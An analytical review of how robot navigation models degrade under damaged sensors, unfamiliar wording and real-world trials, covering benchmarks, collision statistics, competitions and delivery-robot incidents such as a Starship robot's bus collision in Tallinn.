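*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested three systems that follow route instructions (NaVid, Uni-NaVid and ETPNav) and four that search for a named object (VLFM, L3MVN, WMNav and PSL). NaVid, Uni-NaVid and PSL use only colour images, while the others also use depth. The team damaged the colour images in eight ways: motion blur, poor focus, lens flare, spatter, dim light with and without sensor noise, a black disc in the middle of the image, and random frames turned completely black.

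The benchmark's summary score is the share of its normal success rate that a system keeps:

retention = (1/K) Σₖ (success with damage *k* / success with clean inputs)

where K is the number of kinds of damage. If a system normally succeeds in 50% of episodes and two kinds of damage cut this to 45% and 25%, its retention is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. The score compares each system only with itself, so a system that seldom succeeds can still have high retention.

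Poor focus, flare and spatter lowered success rates by an average of 6 to 7 percentage points. The paper gives these losses as percentages, but they match its retention scores only if read as percentage points. The simulated flare is a smooth patch of brightness, which may be less severe than low sun on a real lens. Dim light with sensor noise had a much larger effect, lowering NaVid's success rate by about 29 points and PSL's by about 31. With random black frames, the three camera-only systems lost 22 to 27 points, but ETPNav lost only 15 and L3MVN lost none. VLFM was the most robust to image damage, with a retention of 0.94, compared with 0.62 for NaVid and 0.64 for Uni-NaVid on RxR.

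Newer models are also vulnerable to degraded images. In *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran StreamVLN and JanusVLN on R2R-CE and changed only the images. Darkening them by 80% lowered each model's success rate by about 4 points, and raising the camera by 60 centimetres lowered it by 7 points for StreamVLN and 10 for JanusVLN. Strong motion blur cut StreamVLN's success rate from 57.0% to 35.3%, while JanusVLN lost about 90% of its successes. When the camera swung 40 degrees to the left and right at alternate steps, which is more than a humanoid's camera sways as it walks, StreamVLN's success rate fell to 20.1%.

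Wang, Fang and colleagues' own model, StereoNav, has two cameras and lost only 8.2% of its success rate under the strongest blur. They attribute this small drop to stereo vision. However, in these tests StereoNav also received the goal's exact location, shown as a red dot in its images. A robot with a dot to follow has less need to recognise a blurred doorway, so the comparison does not show how much the second camera helped.

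A new camera can also change how a model reaches its decisions. AwareVLN sometimes writes out its reasoning before it moves. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing the model's simulated camera with a fisheye camera mounted lower down reduced the share of decisions with written reasoning from 12% to 3%. An engineer who relies on that text to investigate accidents could lose most of it after a similar camera change.

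### Damaged depth readings

Random noise in the depth readings cut VLFM's success rate from 50% to 0% and L3MVN's from 50% to 2%. WMNav's fell only from 55% to 49%, and ETPNav's from 56% to 53%. A single robustness score would describe VLFM poorly, because it was the most robust system to damaged images but the least robust to noisy depth.

How a system uses depth data seems to matter more than whether it has any. WMNav chooses its direction from colour images taken all around the robot, and uses depth only to work out where things are. VLFM and L3MVN build maps from depth, and noise distorts those maps. ETPNav does not fully fit this pattern, because it predicts its waypoints from depth alone and still coped with noise. It did worse when patches of depth data were missing, as happens with glass and mirrors, and its success rate on RxR fell to 37%.

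The severity of the damage is partly arbitrary. On a scale from 0 to 1, the team used 0.5 for RxR and the object searches, and 0.6 for R2R. With damaged depth, ETPNav's retention was 0.87 on RxR but apparently only 0.62 on R2R. The instructions and routes also differ, so neither number is a fixed property of ETPNav.

Calculating an expected failure rate from these losses would require measuring how often each fault occurs in use. NavTrust measures only success and path efficiency, so its scores do not separate harmless failures from dangerous ones.

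### Unfamiliar wording

Capitalising important words changed success on RxR by no more than 2 points, but rewriting the instructions in a different style lowered it far more. Jiang and colleagues had a language model produce friendly, novice, professional and formal versions. The friendly and novice versions lowered success by 13 to 18 points for NaVid, 24 to 27 for Uni-NaVid and 26 to 33 for ETPNav. The professional and formal versions, which used rarer words, lowered it by 22 to 26 points for NaVid and 37 to 40 for ETPNav.

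These losses are more troubling than those from a broken sensor, because a person who speaks formally has done nothing wrong and maintenance can't prevent the problem. The rewriting itself may cause part of the loss, since a language model that replaces "sofa" with a rarer word might also leave out a turn from the directions. Adding text to mislead a model also lowered success rates, often by 10 to 30 points.

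Unfamiliar languages caused an even larger drop. Uni-NaVid, whose training instructions were mostly in English, succeeded in 59% of episodes with American English instructions, 12% with Hindi and 11% with Telugu. ETPNav, which was trained in all three languages, stayed between 54% and 60%, so the clear remedy for this drop is to train models in the languages used to instruct them.

### Four repairs and a robot test

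Jiang and colleagues then tested three ways to make ETPNav more robust to damaged sensors. Data augmentation adds damaged images and depth readings to the training data. In distillation, a second network receives damaged inputs and learns to match the decisions of a teacher network trained with data augmentation. Adapters are small trainable layers that the team inserted into ETPNav's image and depth encoders while leaving the original weights unchanged.

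| Repair | Retention, damaged images | Retention, damaged depth |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, new damage in each frame | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Augmentation, same damage for a whole episode | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| As above, with more severe damage | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Distillation | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Distillation is the best all-round choice. The adapters worked best for depth but left ETPNav with a success rate of 14% to 30% on damaged images, probably worse than with no repair. The team attributes this to a mismatch with the image encoder. After augmentation with the same damage for a whole episode, ETPNav succeeded in only 25% of episodes with missing depth data, compared with 66% after distillation. The repairs were trained and tested on the same kinds of damage, so the results provide little evidence about faults that were not simulated.

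Another option is to clean up the image before the model receives it. *FlowDec* (2026), which presents a method for repairing corrupted images during navigation, points out that general-purpose tools are designed to produce images that look good, which are not necessarily images that help a robot steer.

The fourth repair is a language model that rewrites each instruction in the style of the training data before the robot sets off. A fine-tuned Llama 3.2 raised retention by 0.14 for NaVid, 0.20 for Uni-NaVid and 0.32 for ETPNav. OpenAI's o3, given a suitable prompt but no fine-tuning, raised it by 0.03 to 0.20. For safety, the rewriter must also preserve every prohibition. If it drops the "not" from "do not go past the cot", the robot may go past the cot while correctly following the rewritten instruction.

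The team also ran Uni-NaVid and ETPNav on a wheeled robot in a laboratory. With clean inputs, both reached the goal in 25 steps. Uni-NaVid failed both in noisy dim light and with black frames. ETPNav reached the goal in 50 and 52 steps under those conditions, and in 42 and 46 after augmentation. With a professional-style instruction, ETPNav failed and Uni-NaVid took 55 steps. After the language model rewrote the instruction, they took 49 and 33 steps, respectively. The pattern matches the simulator results, but with only one step count per condition, the test illustrates the effects more than it measures them.

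### General models retrained to drive

NavTrust tests systems that their developers built for navigation. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?*, the Nokia Bell Labs benchmark, Salimpour and Hazara (2026) instead fine-tuned five general robot models to drive a wheeled base in simulation. Four are VLAs: NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and the smaller SmolVLA. The fifth, ACT, is an imitation-learning policy without a VLA's broad pretraining. Each model outputs a forward speed and a turning rate.

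The benchmark has five categories of task. For each one, the team first tested the models under their training conditions and then changed something.

| Category | Example | Training episodes | Changes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic movements | Move a given distance or turn by a given angle | 100 to 160 per task | New distances and angles, new order of moves, new scene |
| Longer paths | Follow a red line | 2 or 100 | Longer or shorter lines |
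| Sequences | Visit a person, then a cone, then a chair | 10 | New visiting order, new arrangement of objects |
| Named targets | Drive to the TV, or follow a person | 1,000 for objects, 10 for following | New scene, camera view, starting point, object or wording |
| Obstacle avoidance | Move forward without colliding | 10 per task | One sensor masked |

GR00T did best under training conditions in nearly every task, followed by π0.5. SmolVLA managed some of the tasks, and ACT and OpenVLA-OFT did poorly throughout. A model that already fails under training conditions cannot do much worse when conditions change, so the results for changed conditions are informative mainly for GR00T and π0.5.

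The models coped best with changes in what the camera shows. GR00T's success rate stayed above roughly 70% with new scenes, camera views, starting points and target positions. None of the models coped well with distances and angles missing from the training data, even though a move counted as successful if it ended within half a metre of the right place. A person who tells such a robot to back away 2.5 metres can't rely on it to move that far.

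All five models had difficulty with unfamiliar objects, and none could find Finland's flag, a task that requires general knowledge. GR00T and π0.5 handled "human" in place of "person", but only GR00T could match "the object to sit on" to a chair. When told to visit objects in a new order, π0.5 set off towards them in that order but did not always finish the sequence, while GR00T failed.

### What happens when a sensor disappears

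Obstacle avoidance was the hardest category under training conditions. The robot succeeds only if it keeps moving until the end of the run without a collision, so standing still counts as a failure. This criterion measures safety much better than stopping within 3 metres of a goal does. Salimpour and Hazara trained separate versions of each model with a colour camera alone, a camera with depth, and a camera with depth and LiDAR.

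| Model | Camera | Camera and depth | Camera, depth and LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 8% | 30% | 58% |
| π0.5 | 15% | 30% | 8% |
| ACT | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SmolVLA reached a success rate of 7% with all three sensors. GR00T improved with each sensor, but its best success rate, 58%, is still poor. If the test runs lasted ten minutes, like the longest training runs, that rate would mean a failure about every 18 minutes of driving.

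Adding depth data doubled π0.5's success rate, but then adding LiDAR lowered it to below its original level. The paper does not report the number of test runs, so chance may have exaggerated the drop. Still, a team that adds LiDAR to a model should check that the model can use the data.

In the masking experiment, Salimpour and Hazara took the models trained with extra sensors and hid the data from one sensor at a time to test which sensors each model depended on. Without LiDAR, GR00T's performance dropped sharply, and it often collided or stopped early. Hiding depth data had much less effect on it. π0.5 relied more on its colour camera. The camera-only version travelled competitive distances, and adding depth reduced collisions but sometimes also reduced progress. SmolVLA showed no clear dependence on any one sensor.

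GR00T's dependence on LiDAR may partly reflect how it received the data. Depth came in as an image, but the LiDAR readings were combined with the robot's odometry in the "proprioceptive state", a list of numbers that normally describes the robot's own position and motion. According to NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.6* (2025), the model needs more careful tuning than its predecessor to avoid overfitting, and the developers limited its reliance on state data more strongly during fine-tuning. With only ten training episodes per obstacle task, GR00T could easily have learned links between particular readings and movements that do not hold elsewhere.

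GR00T's LiDAR did not keep it safe when another sensor failed, which is often why engineers add a second sensor. A single network had learned to use all the sensors together and had not been trained with any of them missing. ABot-N0 sends LiDAR data to a separate controller, so a LiDAR failure at least leaves its waypoint model's inputs intact. Training GR00T with randomly masked sensors might also help, much as augmentation helped ETPNav, but the benchmark used masking only for testing.

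### Objects that leave the picture

The sequence task also tests memory, because a robot that has to visit a person, a cone and a chair will lose sight of some of them as it turns. Salimpour and Hazara found no clear evidence that any of the five models remembered where an object was after it left the camera's view. The models seemed to act on whatever was visible at the time. If so, a toddler who crawls out of view beside the robot would no longer affect its decisions.

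Most robot-arm models act on the current image, since the objects they handle usually stay in view. The finding therefore should not extend to navigation models that store earlier frames. Makowski and colleagues tested four of these, CorrectNav, DualVLN, AwareVLN and NaVILA, by blurring their stored images, starting with the oldest. Success on a sample of R2R-CE episodes fell by 1.5 to 9 points with half of the images blurred, and by 20 to 43 points with 90% blurred. At 90%, AwareVLN's success rate dropped from 58.2% to 15.7%, while CorrectNav's was still 35.8%.

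These models clearly use their stored images, although blur may confuse a model as well as remove information. Using past images to follow a route is easier than tracking a person who has moved out of view. None of the experiments tested whether a model slows down for someone it saw two seconds ago.

### Weak models or thin training

The Bell Labs results could mean that general VLAs are poorly suited to driving, or only that the ones tested were trained on too little driving data. Ten training episodes of an obstacle task contain up to 100 minutes of driving, since each episode ran for up to 12,000 control steps at 20 steps a second. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, found that between 1 and 20 hours of data was enough to adapt the earlier π0 to a variety of tasks. The obstacle tasks are at the bottom of that range, and ten long runs offer less variety than a hundred short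 ones.

The sequence task had far less training data, with ten 25-second episodes totaling about four minutes of driving, so GR00T's failure to follow a new visiting order is weak evidence about what the model could learn. OpenVLA-OFT failed even at basic movements under training conditions. Driving a robot forward a set distance takes only a few lines of ordinary code, so this failure more likely came from the fine-tuning than from a limit of the model.

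NVIDIA got much better results from the same GR00T N1.6 after training it for navigation on a large set of simulated drives. *Finetuning GR00T for Point Navigation*, a guide to this workflow, reports success in 86.3% of cases under training conditions and 76.5% under changed ones, across 640 randomised cases. The specialist system that supplied the training data scored 84.7% and 45.6%, so GR00T's success rate fell much less when conditions changed. However, GR00T's task was easier because it received the next ten segments of a planned route along with the camera image, and so did not have to find its own way. The results show that GR00T can learn to drive well, but not that more data would fix its obstacle avoidance in the Bell Labs test.

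Limited training is a less convincing explanation for the models' trouble with unfamiliar objects. They trained on 1,000 episodes, or about seven hours, of driving to named objects and still struggled with new ones. Those episodes included only ten kinds of object, so more variety might help. NVIDIA's developers list unfamiliar tasks as a continuing challenge for current VLAs.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation. Salimpour and Hazara put GR00T on a physical Kelo Robile base without further training and show three episodes, in which the robot drives to a cone, a chair and a box. None of the episodes includes a LiDAR failure with a person in the robot's path.

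## Trials on physical robots

Teams often demonstrate navigation models on hardware with short filmed drives, such as GR00T's trips to a cone, a chair and a box. These videos show that the model can steer a real robot, but not how often it fails, because viewers can't tell how many other drives the team made. Measuring the failure rate takes repeated runs under fixed rules. Most teams make few runs because someone has to watch the robot each time, stop it if necessary and return it to the start.

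*Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Polytechnique Montréal, gives some of the most detailed counts. The group tested five published models on two robots in five places, making 102 runs plus 12 with altered images. The 102 runs cover about 1.9 kilometres, or roughly an hour of driving at half a metre per second. The group tracked collisions in 55 of the 102 runs, and the robot hit something in 25 of those 55.

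### Five models and two robots

All five models steer towards a place shown in a photograph. GNM, ViNT and NoMaD are the Berkeley models from 2022 and 2023. ViNT replaced GNM's plain network layers with a transformer, the architecture behind language models, and NoMaD added diffusion. NaviBridger (2025) starts its diffusion from a learned guess at the path instead of random noise. CrossFormer (2024) is a transformer with separate outputs for different robot bodies.

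The Montréal group used the published weights without further training. They drove the robot by hand along each route to record a chain of images, then had the models follow that chain to the end. A LiDAR system recorded the robot's true position, but the models received only camera images.

| Place | Robot | Route length | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Bunker | 3.7 m | A straight line towards a cardboard box |
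| Office loop | Bunker | 28.0 m | Desks, chairs and drawers |
| Arena | Spot | 20.1 m | Three similar open doors |
| Stairs | Spot | 6.2 m | Two identical staircases |
| Snow | Bunker | 19.0 m | A snowy car park |

The tracked robot Bunker has no collision avoidance of its own, but the four-legged robot Spot has a built-in controller that prevents collisions whatever the model outputs. The group therefore reports collisions only for the corridor and the office loop. The last column of the next table gives the average distance each model drove in the office per collision.

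| Model | Collisions, corridor | Collisions, office loop | Metres per collision, office loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 0/3 | 5/10 | 39 |
| ViNT | 0/3 | 1/10 | 325 |
| NoMaD | 3/3 | 2/10 | 150 |
| NaviBridger | 2/3 | 9/10 | 12 |
| CrossFormer | 3/3 | not run | not run |

In the office, the robot hit door frames, desks, chairs and pillars. Each run ended at the first impact, so it could count at most one collision, and a model that crashed early never reached the remaining obstacles. Distance per collision accounts for this. Ending runs at impact also meant the trials could not test what the models do afterwards. They might back away, or they might keep pushing, as StreamVLN often did in VLN-SAFE's blocking tests.

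Under the ending rule, a robot that crashes cannot go on to signal that it has reached the goal. For every model on both of these routes, collisions and arrival signals add up to the number of runs, so the group's count of arrival signals adds no information to its count of collisions. The group nevertheless treats poor goal recognition in the corridor as a second failure alongside the collisions.

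All of NoMaD's corridor runs ended in a collision, on average 56 centimetres from the goal. The route led towards a cardboard box, so NoMaD may have failed to stop and driven into it. CrossFormer stopped about 1.7 metres short of the goal, so it probably hit something else.

### Newer models and collisions

Guerrier and colleagues' collision counts don't support their conclusion that more recent transformer and diffusion models consistently fail to avoid collisions and that simpler designs may be undervalued. ViNT, a transformer, had the fewest collisions, with one in 13 runs. GNM, the simplest model, had five in 13, as many as NoMaD, which uses diffusion. NaviBridger, another diffusion model, had 11 in 13, but one model's poor results are weak evidence against diffusion in general. CrossFormer made only three runs on the robot that could crash.

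The group also suggests that the training data contains too few obstacles and recoveries. This is plausible for models trained by imitation, but the trials compared finished models that differ in many ways, so they can't separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture.

The study much better supports the narrower conclusion that collisions are common when a camera-only model of this generation steers a robot without a separate guard, even on a route that a person has just driven with the same robot. The study tested none of the video-language models from 2025 and 2026, so it is not known whether the same is true of them. It also had no people in the robot's way, a limitation the group acknowledges.

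### Doors that look alike

In the Arena test, Spot had to leave through one door and enter the third door on the left, passing two other open doors. The models locate the robot by finding the stored image most similar to the live view, and open doors can look much alike in photographs. If a model matches the first door to the image of the third, it places the robot near the end of the route and may signal arrival far too early.

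That seems to have happened often. The models' estimates of the robot's position were off by an average of 7 to 13 images in the Arena, but by only one or two on the stairs. NoMaD and CrossFormer signalled arrival in all five of their runs, but ended an average of 8.0 and 10.6 metres from the goal. ViNT ended 3.1 metres away and GNM 0.9 metres, though GNM made only three runs.

Guerrier and colleagues partly blame an image encoder that they say the four weaker models share. The encoder can't be the whole explanation, because they also describe NaviBridger as using a different encoder and CrossFormer as using the shared one only to estimate distance.

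Collision avoidance does not prevent this kind of error. Spot's controller kept the robot from hitting the door frames but had no information about which room it should enter. A hospital robot could deliver medicine to the wrong patient without colliding with anything on the way.

The study doesn't report how often Spot's built-in controller had to override the models, a very useful safety figure that the runs could have produced. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the models steered cleanly through the doors or the controller had to correct them at every frame.

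### Blur, sun flare and snow

The group repeated the corridor test with motion blur or sun flare added to the stored route images but not to the live camera images. This is like following a route that someone recorded while driving too fast or into low sun. The test gives little evidence of how a robot would perform with its own lens facing the sun, because the model also uses the live image to steer around obstacles.

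Only GNM and ViNT took part, since the other three models had already failed in the clean corridor. GNM signalled arrival in one of three runs with blur and two of three with flare, while ViNT did so in two of three with blur and all three with flare. Both ended within about 60 centimetres of the goal on average, and ViNT ended slightly closer than it had with clean images. With three runs in each condition, chance could easily account for all of these differences. Guerrier and colleagues call both models' navigation reliable under these conditions, which overstates GNM's performance, since it signalled arrival in only three of its six runs.

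The paper also describes diffusion models as fragile under distribution shift. The altered-image test included no diffusion models, so this claim depends on the results from the snowy car park. There, GNM ended an average of 1.1 metres from the goal, NaviBridger 4.8, ViNT 10.0 and NoMaD 10.8. These results don't divide by architecture either, because NaviBridger uses diffusion and ended closer to the goal than ViNT, which doesn't. All four models signalled arrival in all three of their runs in the snow, so the signal isn't reliable evidence of arrival without a measured position.

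### How much a few runs can establish

If a robot's true collision rate is *p* and its runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a collision is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which such a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

ViNT did not crash in any of its three corridor runs, but at 95% confidence its crash rate could still be as high as *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%.

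When some runs do end in a collision, a Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. ViNT's one collision in ten office runs gives a Wilson interval of about 2% to 40%. The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), would give −9% to 29%, but a collision rate can't be negative. For GNM's five in ten, the Wilson interval is 24% to 76%.

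These intervals overlap, but comparing two models properly requires a direct test, such as Fisher's exact test. If GNM and ViNT had the same true collision rate, chance alone would divide their six collisions at least as unevenly as five to one about 14% of the time (p ≈ 0.14), well above the usual 5% threshold. ViNT may well be the safer model, but these runs don't establish it. The difference between NaviBridger's nine collisions and ViNT's one is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.001).

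Three runs per model are too few to show a statistically significant difference in collision rates at the 5% level. Even the most extreme result, no collisions for one model and collisions in all three runs for the other, gives p = 0.10. A team would need roughly 20 to 25 runs with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between collision rates of 50% and 10%.

More runs in the same place would narrow the interval only for that place. Ten loops of one office provide much more evidence about performance in that office than in a ward with trolleys and glass doors. A team limited to 30 runs will usually learn more about reliability from 30 different routes than from 30 repeats of one, although repeats make it easier to find the cause of a failure.

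For long records without an event, there is a convenient shortcut called the rule of three. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/*n* after *n* clean runs. This is where the 30,000 injury-free runs needed to show a rate below one in 10,000 come from. The rule works for time as well:

upper limit on the event rate ≈ 3 / hours without an event

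To show that a robot causes fewer than one injury per 1,000 hours, a team needs about 3,000 hours of operation without an injury. One robot working eight hours a day would take just over a year, and a fleet of ten would take about five weeks. If one injury occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 4,700 hours. Safety standards set far stricter targets for functions such as a protective stop, so engineers can't rely on test driving alone to show that a robot meets them.

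The hours also have to resemble actual use. Three thousand hours in an empty warehouse at night contain almost no opportunities to injure anyone.

### Robot tests in the developers' own papers

Papers that introduce new models usually include some tests on physical robots, but the test rules differ too much between papers for a meaningful ranking of the models.

| Model | Runs on a physical robot | Setting | People | Interventions by an operator |
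|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavFoM | 110 fixed cases, plus videos | An area of 5 by 5 metres for the fixed cases | Targets to follow in 30 cases | None reported in the main results |
| ABot-N1 | 11 illustrated episodes | Streets, shopfronts and indoor halls | Pedestrians and people to follow | None reported |
| Robostral Navigate | Demonstrations on two robots | Not described | Not described | None reported |
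| MIMIC | Four routes of 20 to 400 metres, by day and night | Pavements | One pedestrian, who crosses twice per route | 4 on the 400-metre route |

NavFoM's developers recorded the positions of the robot, obstacles and target in each of their 110 test cases so that they could run a rival model under the same conditions, which is good practice. Fifty of the cases test route instructions, so the results for that task have a margin of error of at most about 14 percentage points. However, the test area was 25 square metres, which is too small for a long corridor or a busy junction.

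*ABot-N1* reports episodes in which a four-legged robot skirts a construction site, follows a person up a staircase and waits for a green light before crossing a road. The developers take this as confirmation of safe, rule-compliant outdoor navigation. A single wait at a crossing shows that the robot can obey a traffic light, but not how reliably it does so. The developers report that ABot-N1 arrived without a collision in 95.4% of simulated indoor runs, but they give no such figure for the physical robot.

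Mistral provides even less evidence from physical robots. *Robostral Navigate* shows the system on a Galaxea R1 and a Hiwonder JetAuto but gives no success rate for either.

Intervention rules can affect what counts as a success. *OmniVLA* (Hirose, Glossop and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that accepts a goal as words, coordinates or a photograph. A later paper, *Training Generalist Navigation Policies via Action Self-Distillation* (2026), ran OmniVLA for comparison on a FrodoBot, a small wheeled rover. Before the rover moved, a person checked the eight actions OmniVLA had planned and requested a new plan if they seemed unsafe or unreasonable. A run with three of these interventions could still count as a success.

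A success rate under this rule measures the model together with its human supervisor, who acted as a runtime guard. The rover carried out all eight actions before taking another picture, so the model couldn't respond to anyone who stepped into its path partway through. The team allowed three interventions for NaVILA too, so the comparison between those two models is fair. But neither result can be compared with TAMP-Nav's 60 successes in 100 trials, where a single safety intervention made the run a failure.

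*Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) comes closest to measuring safety around people. In its trials of a model called MIMIC, a pedestrian deliberately walked across the robot's path twice on each route. MIMIC reached its goals 90% of the time but avoided the pedestrian only 76% of the time. CityWalker, an older model, reached its goals 55% of the time and avoided the pedestrian 18% of the time. Readers given only the goal-reaching rates would not have known that MIMIC failed in about one in four encounters with the pedestrian.

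On the 400-metre route, the team let the run continue after a collision or a wrong turn and counted how often an operator had to take over. MIMIC needed 4 interventions, CityWalker needed 19, and a variant of CityWalker needed 11. This count is more informative than a pass-or-fail result because almost any model will fail somewhere on a long route.

An older measure, the longest distance without an intervention, is much easier to misread because it comes from the best run and tends to grow with the number of attempts. A robot that needs help every 50 metres on average would still cover 120 metres unaided in about 9% of runs, and would have a 61% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs. Shah and colleagues reported maximum distances for ViNT of 45 to 438 metres, depending on the robot, and ViNT went further than GNM on every robot.

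*SidewalkBench* (2026) argues that earlier experiments on pavements were too limited in scale to show whether a model is ready for deployment. It tests nine models on a larger benchmark, but in a simulator.

### Competitions on shared robots

Competitions avoid some of these problems by giving every team the same robot and route. In the BARN Challenge, which tests driving through very tight spaces, a run fails if the robot collides with anything or a human intervenes. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the fifth edition, held in Vienna in June 2026. The organisers built three courses from 200 cardboard boxes, with gaps only a few centimetres wider than the robot, and teams could not access a course before their first attempt.

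The official result counted each team's best three attempts on each course. The final column of the table includes all six attempts per course.

| Team | Simulator score (maximum 0.5) | Official result | Successes in all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN2BOT | 0.498 | 7/9 | 7/18 |
| EW-Glab | 0.488 | 5/9 | 7/18 |
| UFAM + INDT | 0.481 | 0/9 | 0/18 |
| Team Robo | 0.452 | 3/9 | 3/18 |

The top two teams had the same number of successful attempts, so the scoring rule determined the winner. More importantly, the simulator scores were poor predictors of performance on the physical robot. UFAM + INDT scored nearly as well as the leaders in simulation but failed every physical attempt. Another team with a similar simulator score withdrew because it couldn't get its software to run on the robot.

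None of the finalists used machine learning, for the second year in a row, so the results are not direct evidence about foundation models. But even classical software with LiDAR succeeded in at most 39% of attempts when the gaps were this tight, so replacing a camera-only model with a classical planner would not necessarily end collisions.

Learned models compete in the Earth Rover Challenge, in which AI teams and human drivers remotely control the same small rovers on the same missions in cities around the world. It is probably the closest thing to a shared real-world test of general navigation models. In 2025, eight AI teams faced five human drivers in eight cities, and the humans won, according to a member of the runner-up AI team (lasuomela, 2025, *2nd Place in the 2025 Earth Rover Challenge!*).

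The best AI score rose from 15.4 points in 2024 to 23.78 in 2025, while the best human score fell from 42.0 to 30.0. The gap, which the organisers describe as closing fast, shrank by about 20 points, but 12 of those came from the lower human score. The totals depend on the number and difficulty of the missions, so the ratio within each year is a better guide. The best AI went from 37% of the best human score in 2024 to 79% in 2025. The organisers scheduled a third round for the autumn of 2026.

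The points are a weak measure of safety. A rover earns them by getting within 15 metres of a GPS checkpoint, a radius that on many streets includes the opposite pavement, and the fastest team wins ties. The published scoring rules include no deduction for hitting a pedestrian or a parked bicycle. Human drivers and AI models both receive the rover's video about half a second late.

### Blinded comparisons

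Neither the competitions nor the developers' own tests are blinded. This matters because an operator who knows which model is driving may unintentionally give a favoured one an extra second before taking over, and so turn a failure into a success.

Researchers have developed a way to compare robot-arm models that no single laboratory can easily influence. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at different institutions choose their own tasks and scenes, run two anonymous models one after the other under the same conditions, and judge which did better. Their results are pooled into a ranking. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used blinded pairs in *RoboColosseum*, but on a much larger scale, with 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites that included homes, offices and factories.

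Their results suggest how much testing a dependable ranking requires. When pairs were chosen evenly, it took about 1,000 comparisons to reach roughly 90% agreement with the final ranking of eight systems. Choosing the most informative pairs cut that to between 400 and 500. Rankings on different robots agreed only weakly after each model had received the same extra training, but the tasks also differed between robots.

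Nobody seems to have published a blinded comparison of this kind for navigation foundation models. The method would be fairly easy to apply, since an evaluator could run two unnamed models on the same robot in the same hallway. But a ranking only shows which model is better, and both could be dangerous. For the results to be useful for safety, the evaluator would also need to record contacts, near misses, interventions and distance driven on each run, so that an assessor could calculate how often each model fails.

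## Incidents and records from robots in public use

Pavement delivery fleets provide the largest public record of robots moving among people who never agreed to take part in a trial. Starship Technologies alone has made over nine million deliveries in seven countries, according to estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*. Most operators do not disclose which model, if any, steers their robots, and no published account of the incidents below identifies a navigation foundation model as the cause. The incidents are still useful evidence because any robot that crosses roads or shares a pavement faces the same hazards, whatever software it runs, but they can't show how often such a robot hurts someone.

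### What operators disclose about steering

Starship describes its robots as Level 4, a term from a scale for road vehicles. A Level 4 vehicle does all the driving within a stated operating domain and does not depend on a person to take over. The level describes how people and software divide the work, so a robot could qualify with either a hand-built planner or an end-to-end network.

Starship also says on its website that 99% of its robots' movement is autonomous, a figure repeated by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026). Remote staff presumably handle the rest. If the figure refers to distance, they steer for about 32 metres of a two-mile delivery, enough for two or three ordinary street crossings. The percentage doesn't show where they take over. If they mainly help robots past parked bicycles, the software decides when to cross, but if they take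 over mainly at crossings, the fleet's record is little evidence of how the software would manage the most dangerous parts of a route alone.

Serve Robotics, a Californian operator, also has remote supervisors. In August 2025 it announced that it had bought Vayu Robotics, a developer of foundation models for delivery robots. Coco, another Californian operator, relied heavily on remote drivers in its early years, and in 2025 it set up a research laboratory to use its fleet's driving data. Both companies clearly want more learned navigation, but neither announcement establishes which software was steering a particular robot on a given day, information an accident investigator would need.

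An incident record can mislead if it omits who was driving. In July 2026, a taxi with no one at the wheel crashed in Tallinn, Estonia, while a person was driving it remotely. IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* reports that, according to police, the operator stopped at a red light and then drove on through the junction. A vehicle in the bus lane, whose view of the taxi was blocked by other traffic, ran into it. The taxi company, Bliq, attributed the crash to human error and said its systems had worked normally. If a database listed the crash only as "robot taxi crashes in Tallinn", it would be counted against the software.

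The opposite mistake, overlooking a software error, is probably more common. When a remote operator stops a robot just before it rolls off a kerb, newspapers have nothing to report, and the error never enters the public record.

### The red light in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a Starship robot making deliveries for Bolt entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A city bus braked sharply and hit it. The robot could probably still drive, but standing passengers on the bus fell. Tallinn Transport, the city's transport company, reported up to nine people injured.

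*Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026), published by Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, confirmed the collision, several injuries and the robot's departure before the police arrived. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reported Tallinn Transport's account that the bus driver and other road users had noticed the robot approaching. Andrei Novikov, a board member of the transport company, said that the robot drove away after the collision and that the police would investigate why. The company added that leaving the scene without meeting the legal obligations of someone involved in an accident may be an offence.

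Starship disputes that the robot fled. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, the company said its telemetry showed that the robot moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. 凤凰网, citing the newspaper El Cronista, reports that Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, said the robot remained at the scene for about ten minutes and contacted a support team, which moved it off the road. The two accounts differ slightly on the order of events. Either could be consistent with Tallinn Transport's statement, because the robot could have waited ten minutes and still been gone when the police arrived.

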